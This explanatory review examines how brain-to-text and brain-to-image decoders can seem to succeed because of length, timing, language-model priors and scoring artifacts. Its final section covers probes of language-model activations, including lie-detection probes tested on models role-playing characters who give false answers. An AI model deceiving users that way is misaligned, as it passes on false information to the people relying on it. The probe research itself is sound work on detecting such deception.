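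Zhang, Bao and colleagues conclude that EEG-to-text decoding is feasible, and they estimate that about 700 repetitions of each sentence would align EEG with text as closely as translations align with each other. The estimate is a linear extrapolation from 16 repetitions in two people, who were chosen from seven volunteers for their ability to pay attention. Swapping recordings between sentences of the same length would be a more direct test.

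### How length gave the answer away

Noise can also score well without teacher forcing if the recordings differ in length. In their audit of MEG decoding, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a network to predict the next token of a sentence from a recording of a volunteer hearing it. Each recording was as long as its sentence. The network was right 90.6% of the time with real MEG and 66.3% of the time with noise of the same duration. Random guessing would have been right 0.8% of the time.

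Software processes recordings in batches, and all recordings in a batch must have the same length, so it pads the shorter ones with blanks and marks where the blanks begin. These marks give the network the exact length of each recording. At 120 samples a second, a sentence of 3.40 seconds takes up 408 samples and one of 3.45 seconds takes up 414. Sentences of between two and six seconds can have about 480 different lengths, so the length almost identifies the sentence. If the network was trained on another listener's recording of the same sentence, it can produce the words from the length alone.

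When the researchers made all inputs the same length, scores fell to 5.10% for real MEG and 1.53% for noise. Real MEG still did about three times as well as noise, but most of the original 90.6% had come from input length.

To measure the remaining evidence properly, the researchers changed the task. The decoder now had to pick which of 1,464 three-second audio clips a person had been hearing. None of the clips had appeared in training. The decoder chose correctly 44.4% of the time, compared with 0.07% by chance.

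Of the decoder's wrong choices, 95.7% were clips from a different sentence. Given only clips from the right sentence, it chose correctly 88% of the time. The researchers therefore had it pool evidence across recordings from the same sentence. If several of these recordings each give some support to clips from one candidate sentence, the decoder raises the scores of all that candidate's clips. This raised accuracy to 52.1%.

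This correction partly does what a language model would do, but its information comes from the neighbouring brain recordings. The researchers confirmed this by mixing each recording with one from an unrelated moment. Pooling added 8.6 points when the recordings were unmixed, 2.7 points when half of each mixture was the right recording, and nothing when only a tenth was. However, the decoder needs to be told which recordings belong to the same sentence.

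Sentence length nearly became a confound again at this stage, because longer sentences have more clips and so collect more support. Without a correction for this, accuracy rose to 71.2%, which would have made the decoder look much better than it was.

The method produced similar evidence on a Dutch MEG collection, where pooling raised accuracy from 22% to 29%. On an EEG collection, the decoder was right less than 1% of the time, and pooling did not help.

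The audit also tested BERTScore, a popular measure of similarity in meaning. Outputting "the the" for every sentence scored 0.868, while a published MEG decoder had scored about 0.84.

### An fMRI decoder with its brain input set to zero

Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *The Capacity of Thought*, connected fMRI recordings of people listening to stories to Llama 3.2, an openly available language model. They left the model unchanged and trained extra layers that let it use the brain data. For each two-second scan, the system predicted one word from the scan and a few preceding words. The team expected the model to rely on the text, so they blanked out half the words in the prompt during training.

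In one test, the system chose the next word from 100 options and was right 42.86% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. With the brain input set to zero, it was still right about 43% of the time. When the researchers kept the scans but removed the preceding words, accuracy fell to about 0%. The accuracy came from the preceding words, much as it does under teacher forcing.

The test was probably small. The right word was among the system's top ten choices 54.29% of the time, and this figure and the 42.86% match 19/35 and 15/35. If there were only 35 test words, the comparison could have missed a contribution of several percentage points from the scans, but not one large enough to explain the 43%.

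The failure is weak evidence about how much language fMRI can capture. To save memory, the system averaged the signals from brain locations in random groups of about five, which may have blurred the signal before it reached the language model. The researchers also suspect they had too little training data.

### Word timing and the weight of the language model

The strongest evidence for decoding text from outside the head comes from a study that began by finding a shortcut. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) had built a decoder that takes three seconds of recording from the start of each word and decodes all the words of a sentence together. Jayalath and Parker Jones matched its results using an artificial signal, because the overlapping windows reveal how long each word lasted.

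On the MEG recordings that Jayalath and Parker Jones used, decoding words together identified 22.3% of words from a list of 50, compared with 9.5% for decoding them one at a time. But a network that received only the intervals between words reached 22.9%, so the improvement may have come from word timing. The original results from d'Ascoli and colleagues also fit this explanation. Decoding words together failed to help in only two of the nine datasets they analysed, the two reading experiments that gave every word the same amount of time.

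Jayalath and Parker Jones therefore went back to decoding each word separately. The network's own accuracy fell, but its output became far more useful to a language model. They tuned the language model's weight on 50 separate sentences, once for each number of recordings per word. The best weight was 1.5 with one recording, 1 with two, and 0.5 with three or more. The word error rate fell from 65.6% with one recording to 36.6% with five.

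A real signal should behave this way, because averaging more recordings would give no reason to lower the weight if they contained nothing about the words.

Results on a second set of 100 sentences strengthen the case. These sentences were more varied than the simple requests in the main test, and so harder to guess. The language model alone got 91.8% of the words wrong, up from 73.8% in the main test, while the full decoder got 44.8% wrong. The full decoder's lead over the language model alone therefore grew from 37 percentage points to 47.

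The conditions still favored the decoder, which received the start time of every word. With only one recording per word, its lead in the main test was just 8 points. The test sentences were also assembled from single words, so nobody had heard or thought them as sentences.

Timing also matters for newer results. Yang and Duan (2026) report in *MEG2text* that the right word was among their system's ten best guesses 64% of the time. Chance is 20%, since there were 50 candidate words, and the words' start times were known. To interpret the difference, one would need to know how well the same system scores on an artificial signal with the same word timings.

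### Typing in a scanner

Brain2Qwerty, a project at Meta, decodes the brain activity of people typing. Its first version, which appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026, used recordings from 35 volunteers who typed sentences they had just memorised. The Next Web (2026) reports an average character error rate of 29% with MEG and 65% with EEG for this version.

This version cuts the recording into windows around each keystroke, so typing rhythm could have leaked into the input, as word durations did. Jayalath and Parker Jones tested for this using a score that gives every character equal weight, so that common letters can't inflate it. The decoder identified 34.9% of characters from real MEG and 6.8% from an artificial signal with the same timing. Chance is 3.45%, so timing explains little of the decoder's performance.

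The second version, described in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026), used 22,000 sentences typed by nine people, each recorded for ten hours. It does not need the keystroke times. One model turns the signal into characters, another combines the characters into words, and a large language model trained on the brain data produces the sentence. The average word error rate was 39%, and the best participant's was 22%, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*.

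The 29% is the older system's character error rate, and the 39% is the word error rate in the newer system's finished sentences, so comparing them cannot show how much the language model repaired.

Still, a prior alone seems unlikely to reach 39%. In the harder MEG test above, a language model without brain data got 91.8% of words wrong, even though it was given the number of words and had only 92 to choose from. Natural sentences with an open vocabulary should be even harder to guess. If the test sentences were new to the decoder, most of its success must depend on a signal from the typist.

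*Text Without Typing*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports a median word error rate of 66.5% when the system was trained on data from one person and 47.8% when it was trained on data from all nine. The extra people supplied more sentences as well as more brain recordings, so some of the gain could come from a better language model.

The volunteers were healthy and moved their fingers. The system probably relies in large part on brain signals that control those movements, much as the implanted decoders rely on signals from attempts to move the mouth. It is unclear whether the system would work for someone who can only try to type.

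### One reader, 49 hours of EEG

Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, recorded one person for about 49 hours with 19 electrodes. The person read Sherlock Holmes stories one word at a time, for a total of about 240,000 word presentations. The font, size, colour and spacing changed at random from word to word, which made it harder for a decoder to rely on a word's appearance.

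The decoder converts a short stretch of EEG into a language model's representation of a word and ranks the words from 512 presentations by how well they match it. The researchers counted how often the right word was in the top ten, then subtracted the score they got after shuffling the EEG. Without this subtraction, common words such as "the" would raise the score whatever the EEG contained.

In the main test, all 512 presentations and the shuffled recordings came from the same stretch of a story, so recognising the topic or the day of the recording could not help. All 576 versions of the decoder scored above the shuffled score, by an average of 6.7 percentage points.

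The results looked much better on a looser test, in which the candidates came from different passages. The versions with the most access to context gained 19.8 points on average. But 5.9 of those points remained when the researchers replaced each word's EEG with the EEG for another word in the same passage, so that part of the score came from recognising the passage.

The researchers had no separate test set and chose the best point in training using the same data they reported, so they describe the sizes of their gains as upper bounds. Some of the signal is visual, since removing the electrodes nearest the visual areas cut the word-level gain by about a third. Word length may also have contributed, because words of ten letters or more stayed on the screen longer. The highest gain, 16.5 points, came from a version with a 0.9-second window, which was long enough to include the brain's response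 to the next word and therefore a clue to when the current one ended.

*Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026), a later analysis of about 51 hours of reading, adds a correction for networks that process a whole passage. It masks all the EEG, measures how well the network can still score from each word's position, and subtracts that score.

These results show that EEG contains some information about which word a person is reading, but none of this yields readable text. The gain kept growing as the researchers added training data. Marquardt and colleagues also describe a study by Sato and colleagues that used 175 hours of EEG from one person reading aloud. Its decoder picked the right segment out of 512 in 48.5% of cases. This score is far higher, but reading aloud adds signals from the facial muscles.

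### Keywords from EEG

*Brain-CLIPLM* tries to decode less from the signal. It uses EEG from ZuCo to choose about five keywords from a list of 100, and a language model then writes a sentence around them. The researchers rank all the sentences in the reading task by their similarity to the generated one and count how often the right sentence is in the top five. It was there 67.6% of the time with keywords from EEG, 12.3% with random keywords and 91.2% with the correct keywords.

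Decoding keywords worked better than decoding the whole sentence directly, which scored 28.4%. Even with the correct keywords, the system missed 8.8% of sentences, so most of its errors come from choosing the wrong keywords.

Before writing, however, the language model received the five sentences from the reading task that best matched the keywords, and the right sentence was in that collection. The system is therefore closer to a search engine than to a transcriber. Without these example sentences and a prompt to plan the sentence first, the score was 38.2%.

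The random control also scored higher than expected. The reading tasks contain 300 to 400 sentences, so keywords unrelated to the sentence should put it in the top five only 1.3% to 1.7% of the time, but they did so 12.3% of the time. Either the random keywords still carried some information about the sentence, or the decoder was choosing from fewer sentences than the description implies. If it chose only from the tenth of sentences held back for testing, chance would be about 12% to 17%.

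The EEG keywords also beat that figure, so they probably contain some information specific to the sentence. But that information may not come from language areas of the brain, or from the brain at all. The system uses eye tracking to split the EEG into words, and eye movements depend on each word's length and difficulty. The 67.6% is also surprising given how little word-specific information *EEGHyena2* found in the same collection. A stricter control would feed the system the same reader's EEG from another sentence in the same task, with the same number of words.

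### Which results pass the strictest tests

A demanding test of a text decoder would use new sentences, remove clues from length and timing, and require the decoder to do better than both the language model alone and the same decoder given real recordings from the wrong words. The word-by-word MEG decoder from Jayalath and Parker Jones meets all these requirements. It also has the most artificial task of the decoders discussed here, so it shows that MEG can supply words to a language model, but not that anyone could yet communicate this way.

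Brain2Qwerty has the more impressive output, and its first version passed the timing control by a wide margin. The most useful addition for the second version would be its word error rate when recordings are swapped between sentences of similar length.

The audio-matching results from Zhang, Liu and colleagues and the reading results from Marquardt and colleagues also pass strict controls, but they support a more modest claim because both decoders choose from a list rather than write sentences. The keyword system has beaten only random keywords, and the COFETT benchmark only noise, which leaves too many other explanations open. The ZuCo generators and the Llama system failed easier tests than these.

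All the decoders that passed worked on something a person heard, read or typed. Decoding inner speech has been less successful. Marquardt and colleagues describe a study by Csaky and colleagues that used the same five words for silent reading and inner speech. Decoders identified the word 30% to 40% of the time when the participant read it, against a chance rate of 20%. When the participant imagined it, they did essentially no better than chance, with either EEG or MEG. The COFETT participants produced inner speech, but they had read the same sentence moments before, so the recordings may have contained traces of the reading.

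## Decoders that recover meaning instead of exact words

An fMRI decoder can't read a story word by word, because the blood response to each word is slow and overlaps with the responses to the words around it. In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023) instead used a decoder that guesses what the volunteer may have heard, predicts the scans each guess would produce, and keeps the guesses whose predicted scans best match the real ones.

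### Guessing the text and predicting the scans

The decoder first needs an encoding model, which predicts one person's brain activity from the words they hear. Building it takes about 16 hours of scans recorded while that person listens to stories. Suvakovic and colleagues rebuilt this system and also tested their Llama decoder. In their description, an early language model called GPT-1 turns each word and the few words before it into a list of numbers that reflects their meaning. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps its weights small, then learns to use those numbers to predict activity at the 10,000 most predictable locations in the brain.

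To decode a new story, the decoder uses a language model to propose likely next words. If the text so far is "I started to", the language model might propose "cry", "run" and "laugh", from a vocabulary of 4,668 words. The encoding model predicts the scans for each version, and the decoder compares these predictions with the real scans, allowing for noise. It keeps the versions that match best, and the language model continues each of them. The scans are only used to choose between texts the language model has proposed, so a word it never proposes can't appear, however well it would have fitted the scans.

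In one passage, the narrator didn't know whether to scream, cry or run away, and said "leave me alone". The decoder's version had someone "scream and cry", after which a woman said "I told you to leave me alone". "Scream" probably came from the scans, since few stories use the word. "Cry" is less certain, because a language model would predict it after "scream and" anyway. "And then she said" is a stock phrase that the language model could produce in any story, and here it attributed the narrator's words to someone else.

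The encoding model can help check such guesses. If "she said" and "I said" lead to equally good predictions of the scans, the choice between them came from the proposer. If replacing "scream" with "laugh" makes the prediction much worse, the scans supported "scream". The scans can help choose between words only when the encoding model predicts different activity for them.

Tang and colleagues also tested the decoder on imagined speech and silent videos. The videos contained no words, so the decoder and its proposer supplied all the wording. Only the events described could have come from the viewer.

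The next table gives the original scores, as Suvakovic and colleagues report them, and the scores of their own versions. METEOR measures word overlap but also gives credit for synonyms and other forms of a word.

| Decoder | BLEU-1 | METEOR | BERTScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, one story | 0.23–0.25 | 0.16–0.17 | about 0.81 |
| Rebuilt, 10,000 locations, GPT-1 proposer | 0.181 | 0.134 | 0.808 |
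| Rebuilt, 15,000 locations, GPT-1 proposer | 0.185 | 0.140 | 0.810 |
| Rebuilt, 15,000 locations, GPT-2 proposer | 0.195 | 0.144 | 0.813 |
| Llama decoder | 0.003 | 0.029 | 0.772 |

The third and fourth rows use the same scans and encoding model and differ only in the proposer, so the gain between them came entirely from better suggestions. The effect varied between stories. With the newer proposer, BLEU-1 rose from 0.196 to 0.221 on one and fell from 0.193 to 0.179 on another.

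Two tests can separate the scans' contribution from the proposer's. The first changes only the scores that measure how well the proposed text fits the scans, replacing them with random numbers. The decoder still writes fluent stories, but they can resemble the true one only by chance, so their score is a prior-only baseline. The table doesn't include this baseline, and without it a BLEU-1 of 0.2 is hard to interpret.

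The second test erases the decoder's text partway through a story. The proposer continues from the text already written, so one lucky guess about the topic could improve many later sentences. If the decoder recovers the topic from a blank start, the information must have come from the scans.

Training the decoder takes 16 hours of data, which nobody can collect without the subject's help, so the subject has some control. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) cites an argument that cooperation is essential for testing a decoder as well as for training it. This also matters for attribution, because if a volunteer can ruin the output by silently counting while the story plays, the output depends on the volunteer's mental activity and not just on the sound reaching the ears.

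The training requirement has since become less of a barrier. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* reports that researchers have transferred decoders trained on one person's responses to stories to another person by matching the two people's responses to silent films. The second person still has to watch the films in a scanner, but doesn't have to listen to hours of stories.

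### Why similar meaning is weak evidence

In a research note on the Tang decoder, Matuschak gives its word error rate as 92–94% and calls the figure misleading, because the decoder is designed to recover the gist. This is fair, since a good paraphrase can get nearly every word wrong. But scoring the output on similarity of meaning makes it harder to tell how much of it came from the brain recording and how much from the decoder.

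Suppose one person hears "The doctor told my mother the lump was harmless" and another hears "The coach told my brother his place was safe". For both, the decoder outputs "They told us that everything was going to be fine". Someone judging the meaning could fairly call this a loose paraphrase of either sentence, although its word error rate of 111% in each case suggests that it is worthless. Its BLEU-1 score is 0.20 both times, because two of its ten words ("told" and "was") appear in each original. That score is close to those in the table, even though this output needed no brain data.

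The sentence gets credit because it is generic. A language model can write many such sentences, each roughly right about many stories. Even when the scans did contribute, the two people's different thoughts led to the same output, so a reader can't recover either thought from it. "The doctor said it was nothing" would be better evidence, because it fits the first sentence and not the second.

Bad output can also get almost as high a BERTScore as good output, as the high score for "the the" showed. The Llama decoder gained nothing from its brain input, and its output shared almost no words with the story, but it still had a BERTScore of 0.772, compared with 0.813 for the best rebuilt version of the Tang decoder. The comparison is rough, because the two decoders used different people and stories, and the Llama decoder printed only one word per scan, which BLEU penalises.

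Researchers can correct for generic output by scoring each decoded text against passages the subject did not hear, then subtracting the average of those scores from the score for the passage the subject did hear. A generic sentence such as "They told us that everything was going to be fine" would then score near zero, because it fits the wrong passages about as well as the right one.

### Searching for a caption

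*Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) used this kind of correction with a decoder for things people see or remember. Six volunteers watched about 2,200 short silent videos in an fMRI scanner, and online workers wrote 20 captions for each video. A language model turned the captions into features, again lists of numbers that represent meaning. Horikawa then trained a ridge regression model to predict the features from the scans, the reverse of what Tang and colleagues did.

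For a new video, the program predicts features from the scan and searches for a sentence with matching features. It starts from a placeholder with no meaning. In each round, it blanks out some words or inserts new blanks, and a second language model fills them in to suit the context. The program then keeps the five sentences whose features best match the predicted ones, with a penalty for length. After 100 rounds, it outputs the best sentence.

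Horikawa compared each output with the captions of 100 videos, including the right one. The right video ranked first about 50% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. When volunteers recalled a video with their eyes closed, the best of them reached nearly 40%. Text that ignored the scans would stay at 1% however fluent it was, so these results are good evidence that the output depends on the brain signal.

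These results are weaker evidence of detail. A decoder would also pick the right video out of 100 half the time if it sorted videos perfectly into about 60 equally common kinds of scene and guessed within each kind.

Horikawa therefore tested whether word order carried information, as it does in "a bird eats a snake" and "a snake eats a bird". Shuffling all the words of an output, or only its nouns, made it match the right video's captions less closely, even when he chose the most fluent of the shuffled versions. The shuffled sentences still identified videos fairly well, so much of the information was in the choice of words.

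The original order also matched the decoded features better than nearly all the shuffled orders. This is less surprising, because the search selected that order for its match to those features.

A language model could also get the order right from the words alone. Given "man", "horse" and "rides", it would write that the man rides the horse, which would nearly always be correct for ordinary videos. Horikawa acknowledges this possibility and suggests testing unusual scenes, such as a man biting a dog. Pairs of videos in which the same two participants swap roles would be especially useful, because a model that always chose the more typical scene would get one video in each pair wrong.

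In another control, an untrained language model filled the blanks with random words, and the search did not find comparable sentences. A trained model is therefore necessary for finding a good description, even though the scans help determine which description is chosen. Horikawa also trained the regression on features from captions with their words in random order. The output then contained suitable words but made no sense as a sentence.

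Horikawa takes the second result as evidence that the model filling the blanks does not impose grammar by itself. That seems right, but the scans were the same in both versions, and whether the output was coherent or scrambled depended on the captions used in training. The grammar therefore came from the decoder's training, while the scans helped determine what the sentence was about. Horikawa similarly describes the output as a translation shaped by the framework rather than a pure readout of the brain.

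When Horikawa excluded the brain's language areas, the decoder still identified nearly 50% of the watched videos. It may therefore be putting into words something the volunteers had not put into words themselves, so the question "Is that the sentence you were thinking?" might have no correct answer.

In the recall experiment, volunteers read a description of each video before imagining it, and the descriptions came from the same set of captions that Horikawa used for scoring. Because the blood response is slow, traces of the reading could remain in the scans taken during imagining. For most volunteers, scans from the reading period gave results closer to chance, and excluding the language areas lowered accuracy only slightly. Both findings suggest that the mental images contributed, though Horikawa agrees that their effect is hard to separate fully from that of the reading.

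### When every output is a mixture of the training examples

A decoder that predicts features has a limit similar to that of a fixed vocabulary. Shirakawa and colleagues show that ridge regression can only produce

predicted features = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + mₙyₙ

Here y₁ to yₙ are the features of the n training examples, and m₁ to mₙ are multipliers, which can be negative. The new scan affects only the multipliers, so every output is a mixture of the training examples' features. If the examples are too similar, outputs cannot reach large parts of the feature space, which Shirakawa and colleagues call *output dimension collapse*.

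Suppose two numbers describe a picture. The first is 2 for an outdoor scene and −2 for an indoor one, and the second is 2 if the picture shows something furry and −2 if it doesn't. All the training pictures show either zebras on grassland, at (2, 2), or empty kitchens, at (−2, −2). Any mixture of these two points has two equal numbers, so all possible outputs lie on one diagonal line on a graph.

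Now the subject looks at a cat in a kitchen, at (−2, 2). The nearest point on the line is (0, 0), which is neither indoors nor outdoors and neither furry nor bare. Even a perfect brain recording would not help, because every choice of multipliers gives a point on the line.

Noise might move the prediction to (0.5, 0.5), slightly towards the zebras. An image generator could then turn that prediction into a sharp photograph of a zebra on grass. The generator would supply the stripes, the light and the grass, and nothing in the picture would show that the subject had been looking at a cat.

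### Convincing pictures from shuffled scans

Shirakawa and colleagues found this pattern in two published methods for reconstructing what people see. Both predict features from fMRI and pass them to a diffusion model, a program that generates realistic pictures from descriptions. The methods had produced impressive results on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has about 30,000 brain samples per person. But its pictures fall into only about 40 groups, such as giraffes, airplanes and tennis, and the training and test pictures come from the same groups.

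On a second dataset, whose test pictures came from categories that were not in the training data, both methods still produced realistic images, but much less accurate ones. Even when the subject had seen a simple geometric shape, the result looked like a photograph of something else.

The researchers found out why by removing one group of pictures at a time from the training data. When they removed the skiing pictures, for example, the decoder had to recognise skiing without having trained on it. For many of the removed groups, it never placed a test picture in the correct group, and the features it predicted drifted towards the groups that remained.

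Pairwise identification, a common score, hid this failure. It counts a prediction as correct if the prediction is closer to the true picture than to one other test picture. Many of the groups that the decoder could not recognise still scored above the 50% chance rate.

Shirakawa and colleagues also calculated how high this score can go when a decoder recognises only categories. If there are k equally common categories, the decoder separates different categories with accuracy q and guesses within a category, the expected score is

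0.5/k + (1 − 1/k) × q

With two categories and perfect separation (q = 1), the score is 75%. With 40 categories, it is almost 99%, although the decoder can't tell one giraffe picture from another.

Selecting the best images made one of the methods look even better. For each test picture, its published results showed whichever of five generated images was most similar to the picture the subject had seen. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the values at each brain location across the test pictures, which removed any connection between scan and picture, and still got convincing matches when they selected images the same way. The second method had not selected its images this way.

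To test how much detail the generator could preserve, the researchers gave it a picture's true features instead of features predicted from a scan. The resulting images had roughly the right meaning but did not look like the original. Even with perfect brain decoding, much of the appearance would therefore have come from the generator. Horikawa's text search did better on a similar test. It could usually recover a real caption from its features, though it did worse with long ones.

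The choice of score can also hide such inventions. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe images generated from features of CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions in the same way. Pairwise identification was about 75% when the researchers measured similarity with CLIP features, but near chance when they compared pixels. The higher score mostly confirmed that the images matched the CLIP features the generator was given.

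Horikawa's 50% score has a milder form of this problem, because he measured it with the same kind of features that the search had tried to match. The scans must have contained information about the video, or the score would have been 1%. But part of the score may come from the decoded features rather than from the sentence a reader sees. The sentences also matched the right captions better than they matched unrelated ones on ordinary measures of word overlap.

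### More varied examples and sparse models

More varied training data can prevent collapse. In simulations, Shirakawa and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed and increased the number of groups it came from. The decoder never identified examples from a new group when trained on few groups, but with enough groups it identified them as reliably as examples from familiar ones. The number of groups required grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions in the feature space, far fewer than needed to cover every combination of features.

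In the two-number example, adding one more kind of picture to the training set is enough to let the decoder reach a furry indoor scene without training on one. Suppose the set also includes empty beaches, which are outdoors and not furry, at (2, −2). Multiplying this by −1 gives (−2, 2), the position of the cat in the kitchen. The decoder can reach that position because the training examples now vary in both directions.

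Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, point out that a small training set causes the same problem even if its pictures are varied. With 1,200 pictures and about a million features, mixtures of the training examples can cover only a small part of the feature space. They calculated, without brain data, the best prediction that any such mixture could give. For natural images, its error was 70% of that of the actual predictions from brain scans, so better scans alone could have removed less than a third of the error.

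The proposed remedy is sparse regression, which predicts each feature from its own small set of brain locations. Ordinary ridge regression uses the same locations for every feature, so all the features share one set of multipliers. A sparse model might use some locations to predict "outdoors" and others to predict "furry", so its output can leave the diagonal line. But it can learn which locations go with which feature only if the features vary separately in training. If the training data contained only zebras and empty kitchens, "outdoors" and "furry" would always occur together, and the sparse model's output would stay on the line too.

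On real fMRI data, sparse regression reduced the error only modestly, and with CLIP features it gave no improvement. Otsuka and colleagues attribute the small gain mainly to noise in the scans, and note that CLIP spreads each property over many numbers, which leaves less sparsity for the model to use. An older method that combined sparse regression with features from an image-recognition network gave faithful results on both datasets that Shirakawa and colleagues tested. Sparse models can therefore help, but the choice of features also matters.

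Horikawa's decoder also uses ridge regression, so the features it predicts are mixtures of the training captions' features. His videos covered a wide range of objects, actions and events, which should make this limit less severe, but the unusual scenes he suggests would test it directly. The limit affects the Tang decoder less, because its regression predicts scans rather than text, and its output can include any sentence the proposer can build.

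Imagined pictures are harder for these methods to reconstruct because the brain signal is weaker, though the generator can still make realistic images. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, compared published results for five decoders from tests in which people chose which picture a reconstruction showed. Accuracy was 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points lower for imagined pictures than for seen ones, and the decoders ranked differently on the two tasks. A decoder's accuracy on seen pictures therefore doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on imagined ones.

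In every study Zhang, Liang and Zhou reviewed that scored a reconstructed image against a target, the subject was recalling a picture seen earlier. If the subject invents an image, there is no original to compare the reconstruction with. Zhang et al. suggest a possible solution, in which researchers describe a new combination that a computer can also draw by rule, such as a red triangle to the left of a blue square. The subject would imagine a picture that nobody had shown them, and the researchers would still have an image to score the output against.

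## Probes and feature labels in language models

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, similar to those neuroscientists train on brain scans. It is much simpler than a decoder that writes sentences, and it contains no language model that could invent a plausible one. But the person who builds the probe chooses the word it outputs, and that word can overstate what the classifier detects.

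If a probe sorts true statements from false ones with 95% accuracy, it is tempting to conclude that the model represents truth. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the equivalent step in neuroscience the "decoder's dictum": if researchers can decode something from brain activity, they have strong evidence that the activity represents it. The reasoning behind the dictum, as they reconstruct it, has roughly four premises:

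1. If a classifier can tell X from not-X in new recordings, the recordings contain information about X.
2. If a system represents X in its activity, some procedure can decode X from that activity.
3. A state represents X if it carries information about X in a form that the rest of the system can use.
4. A simple classifier reads a state in much the same way as the rest of the system does, so the system can use whatever the classifier can read.

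### Testing the premises

Successful decoding shows that the recordings contain information, but it may not be information about the property the decoder was trained to detect. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, imagine a neuroscientist who trains a classifier to tell from brain scans whether volunteers were looking at living or non-living things. After she dies, a colleague finds the scans and the pictures without the labels. All the living things are small and all the others large, so the colleague trains a classifier for size and gets the same result from the same patterns. Adding pictures of cows and teaspoons would separate the two properties, but a third property might still coincide with one of them.

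It is reasonable to assume that a represented property must be decodable, but decoding a property doesn't show that it is represented. Failing to decode it also proves little. Ritchie and colleagues describe a comparison in monkeys in which single neurons responded strongly to the identity of a face, but a classifier could not identify faces from fMRI scans of the same areas.

Ritchie and colleagues accept the definition of representation for the sake of argument, but Gessell and colleagues point out that it doesn't account for error. A person can mistake a cat for a dog, so a representation must be able to be wrong. Suppose the two classifiers in their story put a cow among the large, non-living things. This is a mistake if the pattern represents "non-living" and correct if it represents "large", and we can't tell which it represents from the classifiers' accuracy.

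The most serious problem is the assumption that a simple classifier reads a state as the brain does. Most researchers use linear classifiers, which add up the measurements with a weight for each, because neurons could plausibly do something similar. But a linear classifier uses any difference in the measurements that improves its accuracy. In one fMRI study that Ritchie and colleagues cite, a classifier decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and only 65% from an area that specialises in motion. The higher accuracy probably came from a quirk in how the early visual areas respond, not from how the brain encodes motion. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* makes a related point with a simulation that decoded the binary form of numbers from their decimal features, which shows that a decoder can succeed even when its scheme differs from the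 system's own.

This premise is more plausible for language models. The components of each layer start by taking weighted sums of the numbers in the activation, so later layers could read anything a linear probe can, though this doesn't show that they do.

One way to defend the dictum is to connect the decoded information to behaviour. In a study of shape recognition, classifiers could decode a shape's category from two parts of the visual system, but only one part showed better decoding when the volunteer answered correctly. Ritchie and colleagues consider this better evidence but still not enough, because an area can carry information that merely correlates with whatever guides the behaviour. They prefer tests in which details of the decoded pattern predict details of behaviour. For example, people take longer to categorise a picture when its brain pattern lies close to the classifier's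 dividing line.

### Categories chosen in advance

A probe's vocabulary is the list of labels it was trained on, and it must assign one of them to any input. Gessell and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs, which ignores what the two have in common, such as fur, and relies on differences, such as how friendly they look. It confidently labels a friendly-looking teddy bear "dog" but can do little better than guess when given a rabbit, which is much more like both animals. A truth probe will similarly assign a score to a question or a line of poetry, though neither is true or false.

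Whoever builds a probe also decides what its labels mean. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions while the models played characters who would get them wrong. One character, a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*, had to say whether British law permits only one political party. The researchers count "yes" as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, and because users would receive the same false information whatever the reason. Someone who defined lying by the character's beliefs would train a probe to give the opposite answer for the same activation.

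### A "truth" probe that reads obedience

A probe can also be accurate for the wrong reason. In an example from von Klinski and colleagues, a model must answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. Let T be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let N be 1 if the answer follows the formatting instruction and 0 otherwise. Suppose the activation contains both T and N. The table shows the scores from three probes, all labelled "truth".

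| Answer | T | N | Probe A: T | Probe B: T + 0.6N | Probe C: N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [13] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| (13) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| [11] | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| (11) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all the training examples are like [13] and (11), the three probes are equally accurate, and the data give no reason to prefer the one that detects truth. Examples like (13) and [11] rule out probe C, which gets both wrong.

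Probe B's flaw is harder to detect because the probe ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. But changing only the brackets moves its score by 0.6. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) uses a score of this form to show that even perfect accuracy doesn't establish what a probe measures. The flaw matters when activations are noisy. With a cutoff of 0.8, halfway between the two training scores, [13] scores 0.8 above the cutoff but (13) scores only 0.2 above it, so a little noise could make the probe label that correct answer false.

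Many published probes behave like probe C. AUROC, the usual score for a probe, is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false answer above every true one. When von Klinski and colleagues tested earlier truth and lie probes on answers like (13) and [11], all but one scored between 0.03 and 0.39. The exception scored 0.956 on these answers but 0.000 on another test, in which the model played a character with a private false belief.

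The tests with characters such as the Party member show how easily such a flaw goes unnoticed. Most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 at separating the characters' false answers from the assistant's true ones. But each kind of answer came with its own instructions, so a probe could score well by detecting the instructions. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the same character's instructions, one probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

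von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts, including examples in which the instructions demanded the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 with the shared instructions. It also scored a perfect 1.000 on the tests for obedience and two other confounding properties, though this is less impressive because the training examples were designed to separate truth from such properties. On another model, an earlier probe came close to perfect on all three tests and still scored only 0.171 with shared instructions, so at least one more confounding property probably remains to be found.

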